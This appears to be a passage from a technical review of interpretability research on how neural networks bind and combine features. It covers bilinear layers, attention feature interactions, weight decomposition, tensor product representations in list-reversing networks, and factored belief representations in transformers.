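Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle by Stephen Casper whose answer was already known. The task was to work out how a classifier labelled digits. It labelled an image "true" if it was similar to one particular "1" or to the negative of that "1", and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the puzzle using several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues had to train a new, bilinear model on the same task, because their method does not work on the original architecture. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden "1". The puzzle suits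 the method unusually well, because a squared dot product has the same value for a pattern and its negative.

They then used the weights to build adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. To each image they added a mask that has dot product 1 with an eigenvector for "3" and 0 with the others in a set of ten. Adding the eigenvector itself might also activate patterns for other digits, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Unbinding vectors for overlapping roles are computed the same way as these masks. The masks lowered accuracy far more than random rearrangements of the same pixels, and pushed the model towards answering "3". In a model without regularization, a mask confined to border pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. This is good causal evidence because the researchers designed the attacks without optimizing them against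 the model's outputs.

### A negation circuit in a language model

A layer in the middle of a language model has no predefined output directions like those for the ten digits, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which they trained on the inputs and outputs of bilinear layers. Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

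One output feature in this model activates on words such as "not" and "never" when the context had suggested a negative word, and it raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its largest interactions pair a negation feature with a feature that predicts negative words, while interactions within either kind are negligible. The two features therefore act like the inputs of an AND gate.

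Two eigenvalues stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66, in the same arrangement as the x₁x₂ example. A sentiment feature on its own matches both eigenvectors about equally, so its contributions cancel. Adding "not" strongly activates the positive eigenvector. An approximation from these two eigenvectors correlated with the output feature's actual activation at 0.66, and at 0.76 for larger values. Each eigenvector mixes negation with sentiment, so a researcher who treated either one as a single concept would misread the circuit. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

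They tested more features in the TinyStories model and in two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variance, so the first eigenvector captures a substantial part of the computation, but less than half.

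The results also depended on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with a two-eigenvector approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The model's weights were the same throughout, so how low-rank a layer appears depends on the dictionary of output features as well as the weights. The improvement with training is encouraging, but a claim about the weights alone would need output directions that do not come from a particular autoencoder.

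### Gates with a nonlinearity

Current language models mostly use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which computes (w·x) times swish(v·x) in each hidden unit. The function swish(z) is *z* multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when *z* is large and positive and close to 0 when *z* is large and negative. If w·x = 2 and v·x = 3, a bilinear unit outputs 6 and a SwiGLU unit outputs about 5.7. Reversing the sign of x leaves the bilinear output at 6 but reduces the SwiGLU output to about 0.3. A quadratic form therefore describes a SwiGLU unit well when v·x is large and positive but badly when it is large and negative, so the eigenvectors computed from the weights of a model that uses SwiGLU do not explain its layers exactly.

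Removing the nonlinearity reduces performance only slightly. In a six-layer TinyStories model, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after the same amount of data. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A parameter, β, controls how sharply the swish function in the model's gate bends, and at β = 0 the function is a straight line. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same extra training without conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. This shows that an existing model can be converted into a bilinear one of similar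 quality. However, the converted model does not explain the original, because the further training changed the weights as well as the gate.

Researchers can also rewrite an ordinary transformer as a tensor without changing the model. Tarasov and colleagues describe TensorLens, a method that expresses the full stack of layers as one fourth-order tensor. But this tensor differs from input to input, so it describes only one run of the model, not a general rule.

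### Depth

Stacking bilinear layers raises the degree of the polynomial. One layer produces products of two inputs, a second multiplies those products together, and *L* layers can reach degree 2ᴸ. Three layers with 256 inputs allow about 500 trillion different products, too many to write out the full tensor.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing it out by working on the layers in sequence. The algorithm first rewrites each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular and of equal scale, and passes the leftover factor to the next layer. It then finds the directions between each pair of layers that matter most to the whole network, and discards the others.

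They tested the algorithm on a three-layer bilinear network for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. SVHN is harder than MNIST, which linear models can solve; a linear model scores only 23% on SVHN. Bilinear networks with one to four layers scored between 83.8% and 86.5%, which was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth. In the three-layer network, the algorithm removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop.

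Analysing each layer's weights separately suggested that the network used the equivalent of 83 to 229 dimensions at the four points between its layers, but the figures dropped to between 2 and 13 when Dooms and colleagues took the rest of the network into account. Single-layer analyses, including the one behind the negation circuit, may therefore make a network look more complicated than it is.

Making a transformer into a polynomial also requires replacing the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) instead computed two sets of scores and multiplied them entry by entry. In language models with about 500 million parameters, bilinear feed-forward layers did about as well as SwiGLU. A model that also had bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, and had about 10% more parameters.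 Smaller versions did much worse, perhaps because Riggs reused settings that others had tuned for softmax attention. Riggs estimates that the bilinear version is between 15% worse and 10% better. Riggs tested performance and left interpretation for later work.

The polynomial degree of such a model grows quickly with depth. Each of the two attention scores multiplies two activations, and the value is a fifth factor, so one bilinear attention layer has degree five. A following bilinear layer doubles the degree to ten, and twelve such blocks could reach degree 10¹².

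Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that some questions about these huge polynomials can still be answered exactly. They define a cosine similarity between two polynomial networks, which equals 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. They calculate it layer by layer from the weights, without test data. In one experiment, they continued training an SVHN classifier after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". Comparing the models on clean images did not reveal the resulting backdoor, but the weight-based similarity showed a change and located it in the output for "9". Because the method compares two networks, finding the backdoor this way required a copy of the model from before the change. They also ran the method on a two-layer language model with bilinear attention.

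### Attention scores

Attention contains an exact bilinear form in models already in use. Before the softmax, the score of a query token with activation x and a key token with activation y is xᵀMy. Because x and y come from different positions, xⱼyₖ and xₖyⱼ generally differ, so averaging M with its transpose would change the score. A head can therefore let "is" attend strongly to "it" without letting "it" attend strongly to "is".

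Suppose that the activations are sums of features, x = 2f₁ + f₂ and y = 3g₁ + g₂. Multiplying out gives

xᵀMy = 6f₁ᵀMg₁ + 2f₁ᵀMg₂ + 3f₂ᵀMg₁ + f₂ᵀMg₂.

Each term corresponds to a pair of features, one from the query token and one from the key token. A large term identifies a pair that made the head attend.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied this expansion to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used features from sparse autoencoders at every layer, with extra terms for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. It also calculated how much each attention head contributed to the connections between features, to identify which heads to examine.

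In one prompt, the model has to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that "yellow" features on the query side, paired with "banana" features on the key side, raised the attention scores of one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, and lowered those of another group, the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed both effects. The concordance heads led the model towards "Yes", and the discordance heads led it towards "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated colour.

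They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the query input to these heads. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, by pairing a feature for numbers that increase in steps of five with a feature for "5". In both cases the useful information is in the pair, since "yellow", for example, is evidence for neither answer until the model combines it with the object.

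In another example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The relevant heads matched "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", and separately matched one feature for names of aunts and uncles with another. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, were weak. The table of interactions therefore has rank at least two, so the score is not the product of a single property of the query and a single property of the key.

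The interventions provide stronger evidence than a list of large terms would. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", removing the aunt-and-uncle feature from the key side of 3–10% of the heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating the name. It took that many heads partly because later heads compensated. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

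A score does not fully explain attention, because the softmax normalizes it against the scores of every other token. A term that adds the same amount to every position's score has no effect, however large it is. Kamath and colleagues can see the terms for competing positions but have no automatic way of finding the important ones. Rotary position encoding makes M depend on the distance between the tokens, though the score is still bilinear at each distance. The explanation stopped at the error terms in prompts where the autoencoders reconstructed the activations poorly.

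Later work has found less literal kinds of matching. A 2026 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied the expansion to a head that attends between rhyming words such as "dream" and "gleam". One of the head's leading interactions involved a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, whereas a head that copies exact tokens would use the token's identity. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space of queries and keys into low-rank parts and found that attention scores are high when features in the query and key align within one of these parts.

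### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

Both methods so far need a list of features from somewhere else. *Parameter decomposition* tries to find the parts of the computation directly in the weights, by splitting a weight matrix into a sum of outer products uvᵀ. Each part reads the direction v from its input and writes the direction u to its output.

A matrix can be written as a sum of outer products in many ways. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of two outer products, one for each axis, and also half the outer product of (1, 1) with itself plus half that of (1, −1) with itself. Methods therefore need a further criterion, usually that the network should need few parts on any given input.

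*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies a strict version of this criterion. For each input, a second network predicts which parts are necessary. Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, must leave the model's output unchanged, and training includes an adversarial search for combinations that change it. This rules out some false explanations. For example, if two parts cancel each other, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so both count as necessary.

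The decomposition split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into parts. The model has ordinary feed-forward layers, which the method can handle because it splits only the matrices and leaves the nonlinear functions in place. Of 38,912 available parts, 9,972 were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. In runs with between half and four times as many parts available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparse dictionaries that imitate feed-forward layers, by contrast, grew roughly in line with their capacity. This suggests that the model, not the researcher, determines how many parts the method finds.

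In attention layers, the score becomes a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. In one pair, the query part responds to verbs such as "is" and the key part responds to "it", so together they detect phrases like "it is". Another pair makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts hardly changed the average attention. This pair acts across several attention heads, so treating each head as a unit would have split up the mechanism.

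The reconstruction is still rough. The original model's loss was 2.71, and all the parts together gave 2.72. With only the necessary parts the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training computation. The adversarial guarantee is also limited. The model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 160 steps made them useless. (Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable either.)

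The newest results cover larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone do not determine the right decomposition, and therefore tie each part to a feature of the model's activations. A part is active only when its feature is, and the parts together must reproduce the output of the weight matrix they come from. Bushnaq's method instead scores parts mainly by the model's final output, which gives a weaker training signal in deep networks.

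Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts that activate a part and one that does not, and had to find the odd one out. Chance is 0.20:

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

They also deleted parts of the weights to suppress chosen features. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting the parts linked to one feature was 6.7 times as selective as deleting random parts. With Bushnaq's method, deletion was no more selective than random. Even the better edits changed the target feature only about 5% as much as they changed the other features.

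The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the older method, which its developers built to decompose a whole model at once. Cao and colleagues did use their own method to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They recovered pieces of a known circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Removing one query part and one key part from a head in this circuit largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

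However, they dropped the requirement that the parts add up to the original matrix, so the parts approximate what the matrix does on typical activations. This makes them a model of the weights' behaviour, not strictly a division of the weights, and weakens the original argument that a rule found in the weights will hold on untested inputs.

### What a bilinear design shows about storage

Any two weight matrices W₁ and W₂, even random ones, define a third-order tensor, and every attention head has a matrix M. These objects follow from the architecture, so their existence is not evidence about what a network has learned. Tarasov and colleagues make the same point when they write that bilinear layers "impose" multilinear structure. The evidence is that training has in many cases produced readable patterns, interactions that affect the output and only a few large eigenvalues, none of which the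 architecture guarantees.

This evidence concerns how the layers compute. The activations that enter and leave them are vectors, and most of the methods explicitly treat these vectors as sums of directions. Pearce et al. and Kamath et al. both multiply pairs of dictionary features. A rank-one part of a weight matrix maps the input's component along one direction to an output along another. These results are therefore compatible with additive storage, and the features that the bilinear forms combine are directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

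A bilinear layer can create product structure in its output, but the architecture guarantees part of that structure. Suppose the input is f + r, a filler plus a role. The terms that combine the two are linear in f and linear in r, so they have the form W(f ⊗ r) for some matrix W. If the input vector for "kittens" is 0.8 cats + 0.6 dogs, then in every role its combined terms will be 0.8 times those for "cats" plus 0.6 times those for "dogs", whatever the network has learned. Finding the same weights across roles would be strong evidence for tensor products in an ordinary network, but it is nearly automatic in a bilinear layer.

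Multiplication also does not solve the binding problem on its own. If one activation contains cats + dogs + subject + object, the layer produces all four pairings of word and role, so it is still unclear which word has which role. The network has to bind each word to its role before or while it combines the words into one activation.

A bilinear layer may add features as well as multiply them. Dooms and colleagues gave their SVHN network a constant input of 1, which let it add features by multiplying each one by the constant and summing the results. In the first two of its three layers, terms involving the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices, so those layers were mostly adding features. Most of the multiplication between features happened in the last layer.

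## Controlled experiments on small networks

A network that can reverse any short list must store which item was in which position. List tasks are therefore a good way to test for product structure in ordinary networks, whose layers are not designed to multiply features. Researchers already know what information the activations must contain and only need to find out how the network encodes it.

### Replacing an encoder with a formula

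McCoy and colleagues explain their method, DISCOVER, with a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An *encoder* reads the letters one at a time and updates a vector of 64 numbers after each. A *decoder* then receives only the final vector and writes the reversed list. Both are *gated recurrent units*, or GRUs, which are recurrent networks in which learned gates control how much of the old vector to keep at each step.

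The researcher first chooses a *role scheme*, a rule for assigning a role to each letter. The letters are the fillers. Next, the researcher trains a separate model that consists only of the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the output as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. The researcher then gives this output to the original decoder, without retraining it, and counts how many lists the decoder writes entirely correctly.

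Giving the decoder the formula's approximations of the encoder's vectors shows which approximation errors affect the output. In one of Zhang and McCoy's list-reversing networks, the formula left about 17% of the variance in the encoder's vectors unexplained, but the decoder still reversed every test list correctly.

The choice of role scheme is a hypothesis about what the network keeps track of. For lists of up to six letters, McCoy's group compared five schemes:

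| Role scheme | Number of roles | Role of M in Q M Z C |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6 | second |
| Right-to-left | 6 | third from last |
| Bidirectional | 21 | second, and third from last |
| Wickelroles | 729 | between Q and Z |
| Bag-of-words | 1 | present |

The bag-of-words scheme is a control. It gives every letter the same role, so the formula can represent which letters are in the list but not their order.

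*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) applied an earlier version of the method to GRU networks that copied lists of digits. For networks that read from left to right, bidirectional roles gave the correct output more than 99% of the time, left-to-right roles 87% and right-to-left roles 11%. For networks that combined the digits along the branches of a tree, only roles based on tree positions worked. No role scheme worked for networks that read the list in both directions, but those networks themselves copied only 83% of lists correctly.

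The same study found much less structure in four sentence encoders of the time. On most tests, the bag-of-words formula approximated them about as well as any other. The clearest exception was a test of whether one sentence follows from another. For one tree-based encoder, a classifier made the same prediction from the approximation as from the original encoding in 76% of cases with tree roles and 58% with bag-of-words roles. So the method can fail, and an encoder can be useful while storing little about word order.

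### Four architectures, three tasks

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues experimented with more kinds of network. They trained networks to copy a list, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. Two of the networks, a GRU and a plain feed-forward network, compress the list into one vector. A standard Transformer produces one vector per letter, and each vector needs to hold only that letter and its position. The researchers therefore added a *bottleneck Transformer*, whose decoder has access only to the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

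There were ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of architecture and task, and each network was fitted with five role schemes, for a total of 600 fits. With bidirectional roles, the decoder's average accuracy was above 99% in every combination except the reversing bottleneck Transformer, where it was 97.3%. The bag-of-words formula did badly in every combination. Left-to-right roles tended to do better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing, but neither worked in most of the interleaving networks.

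Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in every combination despite having about 35 times as many roles, so the number of parameters alone does not explain the advantage of bidirectional roles. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the bag-of-words formula worked fairly well for all four architectures. Its failure on the other tasks therefore reflects what those networks store.

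The edits described earlier, which replace one letter's pair vector with another's, also worked. For the three architectures that hold the list in one vector, the decoder produced the edited list almost every time.

These results show that the encodings are close to sums of vectors, one for each letter-position pair. They don't yet show that each pair's vector factors into a letter part and a position part. Because the filler vectors had 20 entries for 26 letters, the factored formula is almost as flexible as a lookup table with a separate vector for each pair. As explained earlier, only pairs left out of the fit can distinguish the two.

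### Withheld pairs

To test this, McCoy's group fitted the formula again without any list that had A in first place, B in second, C in third, D in fourth, E in fifth or F in sixth. The networks themselves had trained on all of these letter-position pairs. The group then tested the formula on six-letter lists containing one to four of the withheld pairs.

Even a formula with no information about the withheld pairs could do well by elimination. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W and the pairs for A, C and D are withheld. The formula places M, Q and W correctly, which leaves three letters for three positions. If the encoding still shows which letters are present, a random arrangement of those three is right one time in six. In general, elimination succeeds with probability 1/n! for *n* withheld pairs, which is 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0.04 for one to four pairs. This baseline is generous, since guessing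 each missing letter from the whole alphabet would almost never work. A list with a single withheld pair can't show whether the formula works on withheld pairs, because elimination always gets that pair right.

For lists with several withheld pairs, average accuracy was well above the baseline in every combination except the interleaving Transformer. Some combinations stayed almost perfect with four withheld pairs, while others varied widely between runs. The clearest results are for the two withheld pairs used for tuning (B in second place and E in fifth), where elimination gives 0.5. Feed-forward networks scored 1.00 on all three tasks, GRUs between 0.88 and 1.00, and bottleneck Transformers between 0.92 and 0.99. These figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers tuned the penalty described earlier, which pushes vector entries to zero, to maximize them. The penalty made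 a large difference in one case, the interleaving bottleneck Transformer, which scored only 0.54 without it.

The exception, the interleaving Transformer, scored 1.00 on the tuning pairs and failed on the others, so the result may depend on which letters and positions are missing. This failure matters less than one in another architecture would, because each vector in a standard Transformer holds only one pair, so plain addition could also pass the test. The strong evidence comes from the other three architectures, which store several pairs in one vector.

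McCoy's group checked the test on two encoders whose structure they knew. One was the random table of pair vectors described earlier, and the other computed tensor products from random filler and role vectors. They trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have given even the table some regular structure. The decoders copied lists with over 99% accuracy. On withheld pairs, the formula still worked for the tensor product encoder but failed for the table, so success on these pairs depends on reusable structure in the encoder.

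### Information that linear probes miss

Zhang and McCoy ran similar experiments on GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network, with hidden vectors of 256 or 512 numbers and lists of six items from a vocabulary of 20. When the formula replaced the encoder, the decoder wrote at least 99.9% of the lists correctly in all six combinations of network and task. Linear probes trained to read one position at a time did much worse in some of these combinations. In the list-reversing GRU, a probe identified the last item perfectly but the first item only 58.7% of the time.

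The probe was most accurate for the positions the decoder outputs first. When the GRU reversed lists, accuracy rose steadily from the first position to the last. When it copied lists, accuracy was highest at the earliest positions. The representation contained all the information, since the decoder used it, but a linear probe could recover only part of it.

(Zhang and McCoy's own held-out test is weaker than the one above. They withheld one item at each position and tested on lists with at least one withheld pair, and in random lists of this kind nearly nine in ten would have exactly one. Elimination alone would therefore average about 94%. The simplest recurrent networks scored 100% on both tasks, but the other four results, between 82% and 96%, were at most slightly better than elimination. The fit to the vectors is more informative: the explained variance fell only from 95% to 93% on average,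 whereas losing one of six pairs entirely would cost roughly a sixth.)

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoding that would produce this pattern. The researchers trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine items from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks gave each item one direction, whatever its position, and encoded the position in the length of the vector. The researchers call this an "onion" representation because the decoder has to remove the largest layer before it can read the next.

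A two-dimensional example shows why a linear probe fails. Let item A be (1, 0) and item B be (0, 1), and multiply the first item in a list by 1 and the second by 0.1. The four possible lists are then:

| List | Vector | After removing the first item |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| A B | (1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| B A | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| B B | (0, 1.1) | (0, 0.1) |

All four vectors lie on one straight line, in the order shown. A single cut in the middle separates the lists that start with A from those that start with B. But the second item alternates along the line, so no single cut can separate the lists by their second item. After the decoder writes the first item and subtracts it, the second is easy to read.

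Csordás's group tested three accounts by editing the hidden vector and checking whether the decoder wrote the intended new list. The first assumes that each position has its own subspace, which the researchers searched for by learning a rotation of the hidden space. The second assumes a subspace for each pair of neighbouring items. For the onion account, changing the item at position *j* means adding s ⊙ (new − old), where the two item vectors are learned and s is a vector of scales. Each entry of s has the form gγʲ + βj + b, with its own learned constants, so it can shrink exponentially with position. The table gives the proportion of edits that worked, by the size of the hidden vector:

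| Hidden size | Subspace per position | Subspace per neighbouring pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The gates in the networks support this reading. In a network of size 64, they close gradually and together as the list goes on, so later items enter with less weight. In a network of size 1,024, different groups of gate entries close sharply at different times, which gives each position its own part of the vector. Lack of space is a plausible reason for the smaller network's onion representation, because storing 30 items in nine positions would otherwise need 270 separate directions instead of 30.

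The onion edit also works on the large networks, although they have linear subspaces for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's separate scales for each entry are flexible enough to imitate the sharper gates. So a successful onion edit identifies an onion representation only when the linear edits fail. Probes give further evidence that the small networks use an onion representation. At size 64, neither linear probes nor small nonlinear networks that predicted the whole list at once could decode it, while a probe that removed one item at a time was about 98% accurate.

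Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. This is right if "linear" means that a linear probe can read every feature, but the vector is still a sum of item directions with different strengths, as the additive form requires. The onion illustrates the distinction Garg and colleagues draw between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly.

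An onion is also a tensor product representation. If all entries share one scale, the role vectors are single numbers, such as 1 and 0.1, and the outer product of an item with its role is the scaled item. With a separate scale for each entry, the scaled item s ⊙ f is the diagonal of the outer product f ⊗ s, which a linear map can extract. Single-number roles are never linearly independent of one another, so no linear unbinding vector exists. A tensor product formula can therefore reproduce such an encoder's output exactly while every linear probe for the later items fails. Zhang and McCoy use this kind of structure to explain their own probe results. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

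How far this finding extends is uncertain. An onion representation suits a network that must recall items in a fixed order, but would work poorly if the network needed them in any order. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs. They argue that large language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not look for onion representations in those models.

### Networks that learn group multiplication

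In list tasks the network mainly has to store pairs. Other experiments give a network two inputs to combine. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Given two of these rearrangements, *a* and *b*, the network must output *ab*, the result of doing *b* and then *a*. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a *group*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that small networks solve this task with matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element *a* so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when *c* is the right answer. For example, one representation of the six rearrangements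 of three cards by 2-by-2 matrices gives the right answer a score of 2 and every wrong answer 0 or −1. As evidence, they reported that entries of such matrices accounted for most of the learned embeddings and that the networks' output scores followed the predicted traces.

If this account were right, it would be a clear case of a network using stored numbers as a matrix. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion about networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items. It reports neurons that depend on *cosets*, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the item in place 2 to place 4".

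Two simplified neurons show how this can work without multiplying matrices. Each place *k* has a different number f(k). Suppose *b* moves the card in place 2 to place *p*, and *a* moves the card in place *q* to place 4. One neuron computes ReLU(f(p) − f(q)), and the other computes ReLU(f(q) − f(p)). Both output zero exactly when p = q, meaning that *ab* moves the card in place 2 to place 4. The network can use many such pairs to rule out wrong answers.

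Both inputs to the same neuron can also be written as weighted sums of entries of representation matrices. Let P(b) be the matrix that rearranges a list of five numbers the way *b* rearranges cards, and let eₖ be the vector with a 1 in place *k* and zeros elsewhere. Then f(p) = fᵀP(b)e₂ and f(q) = e₄ᵀP(a)f, where f is the vector of the five numbers. Finding such entries in the weights therefore does not show that the network multiplies the matrices, as the matrix account claims, because a network that only compares two numbers would contain them too.

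*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) developed this connection. It proposes that neurons read representation matrices along vectors from a finite set that the group rearranges, as it does e₁ to e₅ in the example. The cosets follow from this structure. The researchers tested the explanation by turning it into a proof about each trained network's accuracy, which is a demanding test because a correlation that leaves part of the computation unexplained is not enough. For the group of five-card rearrangements, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it would take to check every input. The earlier explanations alone did not yield a useful guarantee.

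These networks combine their inputs in a way that depends on the pair, and matrices help describe their weights. But according to the best current explanation, the networks do not multiply matrices. The explanation of the modular addition network mentioned earlier changed in a similar way.

### Joint and separate beliefs

The strongest evidence against one kind of product structure comes from networks that have to track several unrelated things. Suppose a text depends on two hidden switches, and a reader thinks the first is on with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. The reader can store these two numbers separately, or store the outer product of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), which gives the probabilities of all four combinations: 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. Storing all four probabilities adds no information if the switches are independent. It is necessary if, say, the switches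 are always both on or both off, because two separate numbers don't record that connection.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers store beliefs about several hidden processes separately or as one joint belief. They generated data from five processes that each emitted a symbol at every step, then merged the five symbols into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token showed that it had parts. A belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so separate storage needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the full joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

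After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The main model had only 120 dimensions, but the result also held in models with 480, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain it. The five processes had nearly perpendicular subspaces, whose dimensions added up to 14, compared with 12 for all five together. The separation was already visible in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Transformers also learned separate subspaces when each process depended on the symbols of the earlier ones, as long as beliefs about the processes could still be updated separately.

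This result counts against the idea that networks multiply the *contents* of different slots together, but it is compatible with binding each content to a role. If five role vectors are perpendicular, the sum f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + f₅ ⊗ r₅ flattens into five separate blocks, one per role, which is the arrangement Shai and colleagues found. The large GRUs that gave each list position its own subspace also fit this description. We would need a test like the one with withheld pairs to determine whether the processes also share a common set of filler vectors, as the factoring claim requires.

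The joint version had no advantage in the first experiments, so its absence is not very surprising. Shai's group therefore put separate storage at a disadvantage by replacing some tokens with random ones. A reader of the sequence cannot tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five processes, so the best predictions require some joint information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the noise level. They stayed close to that number for the rest of training when there was little noise, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with a separate memory vector, also tended towards separate storage, though the separation was less clean in larger networks.

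These networks learn separate subspaces first, and add dimensions later when the noise makes predictions from separate beliefs sufficiently worse. The low counts don't prove that the early networks contain no products, because the 95% threshold could miss joint information in directions with little variance.

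## Tensor products fitted to language-model activations

The list networks had to record the position of every letter to do their tasks. Language models, by contrast, learn from ordinary text, and their design does not require them to pack a sentence into one vector. Two studies from August 2026 fitted the tensor product formula, W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, to language-model activations. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the formula can replace a model's activations, and Zhang and McCoy tested whether it explains why other interpretability methods succeed.

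### Sentences stored at the full stop

In the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, the activation at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the full stop is the first place where information about the whole sentence is available. Earlier studies had found that such information collects at punctuation marks. They took the activation at the full stop from five layers, ranging from the first to the last, in each of seven open-weight models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

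A language model has no component that turns this activation back into a sentence, so the researchers trained decoders to do it. Each decoder received one vector and had to write the words before the full stop, with every word correct. There were three kinds of text:

- lists of three to five nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness", from a vocabulary of 300
- simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 occupations and 16 verbs
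- longer sentences with relative clauses, passives or two clauses.

The decoders reconstructed the simple sentences perfectly from every layer of every model. They usually got more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the longer sentences right. The activations at the full stop therefore encode much of the preceding text, including its order.

The researchers then fitted the formula to the activations and gave its output to the same decoders. For lists, roles that count positions from both ends worked about as well as the real activations. Roles based on the preceding word did much worse, although there were 301 of them and only 12 position roles. For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy.

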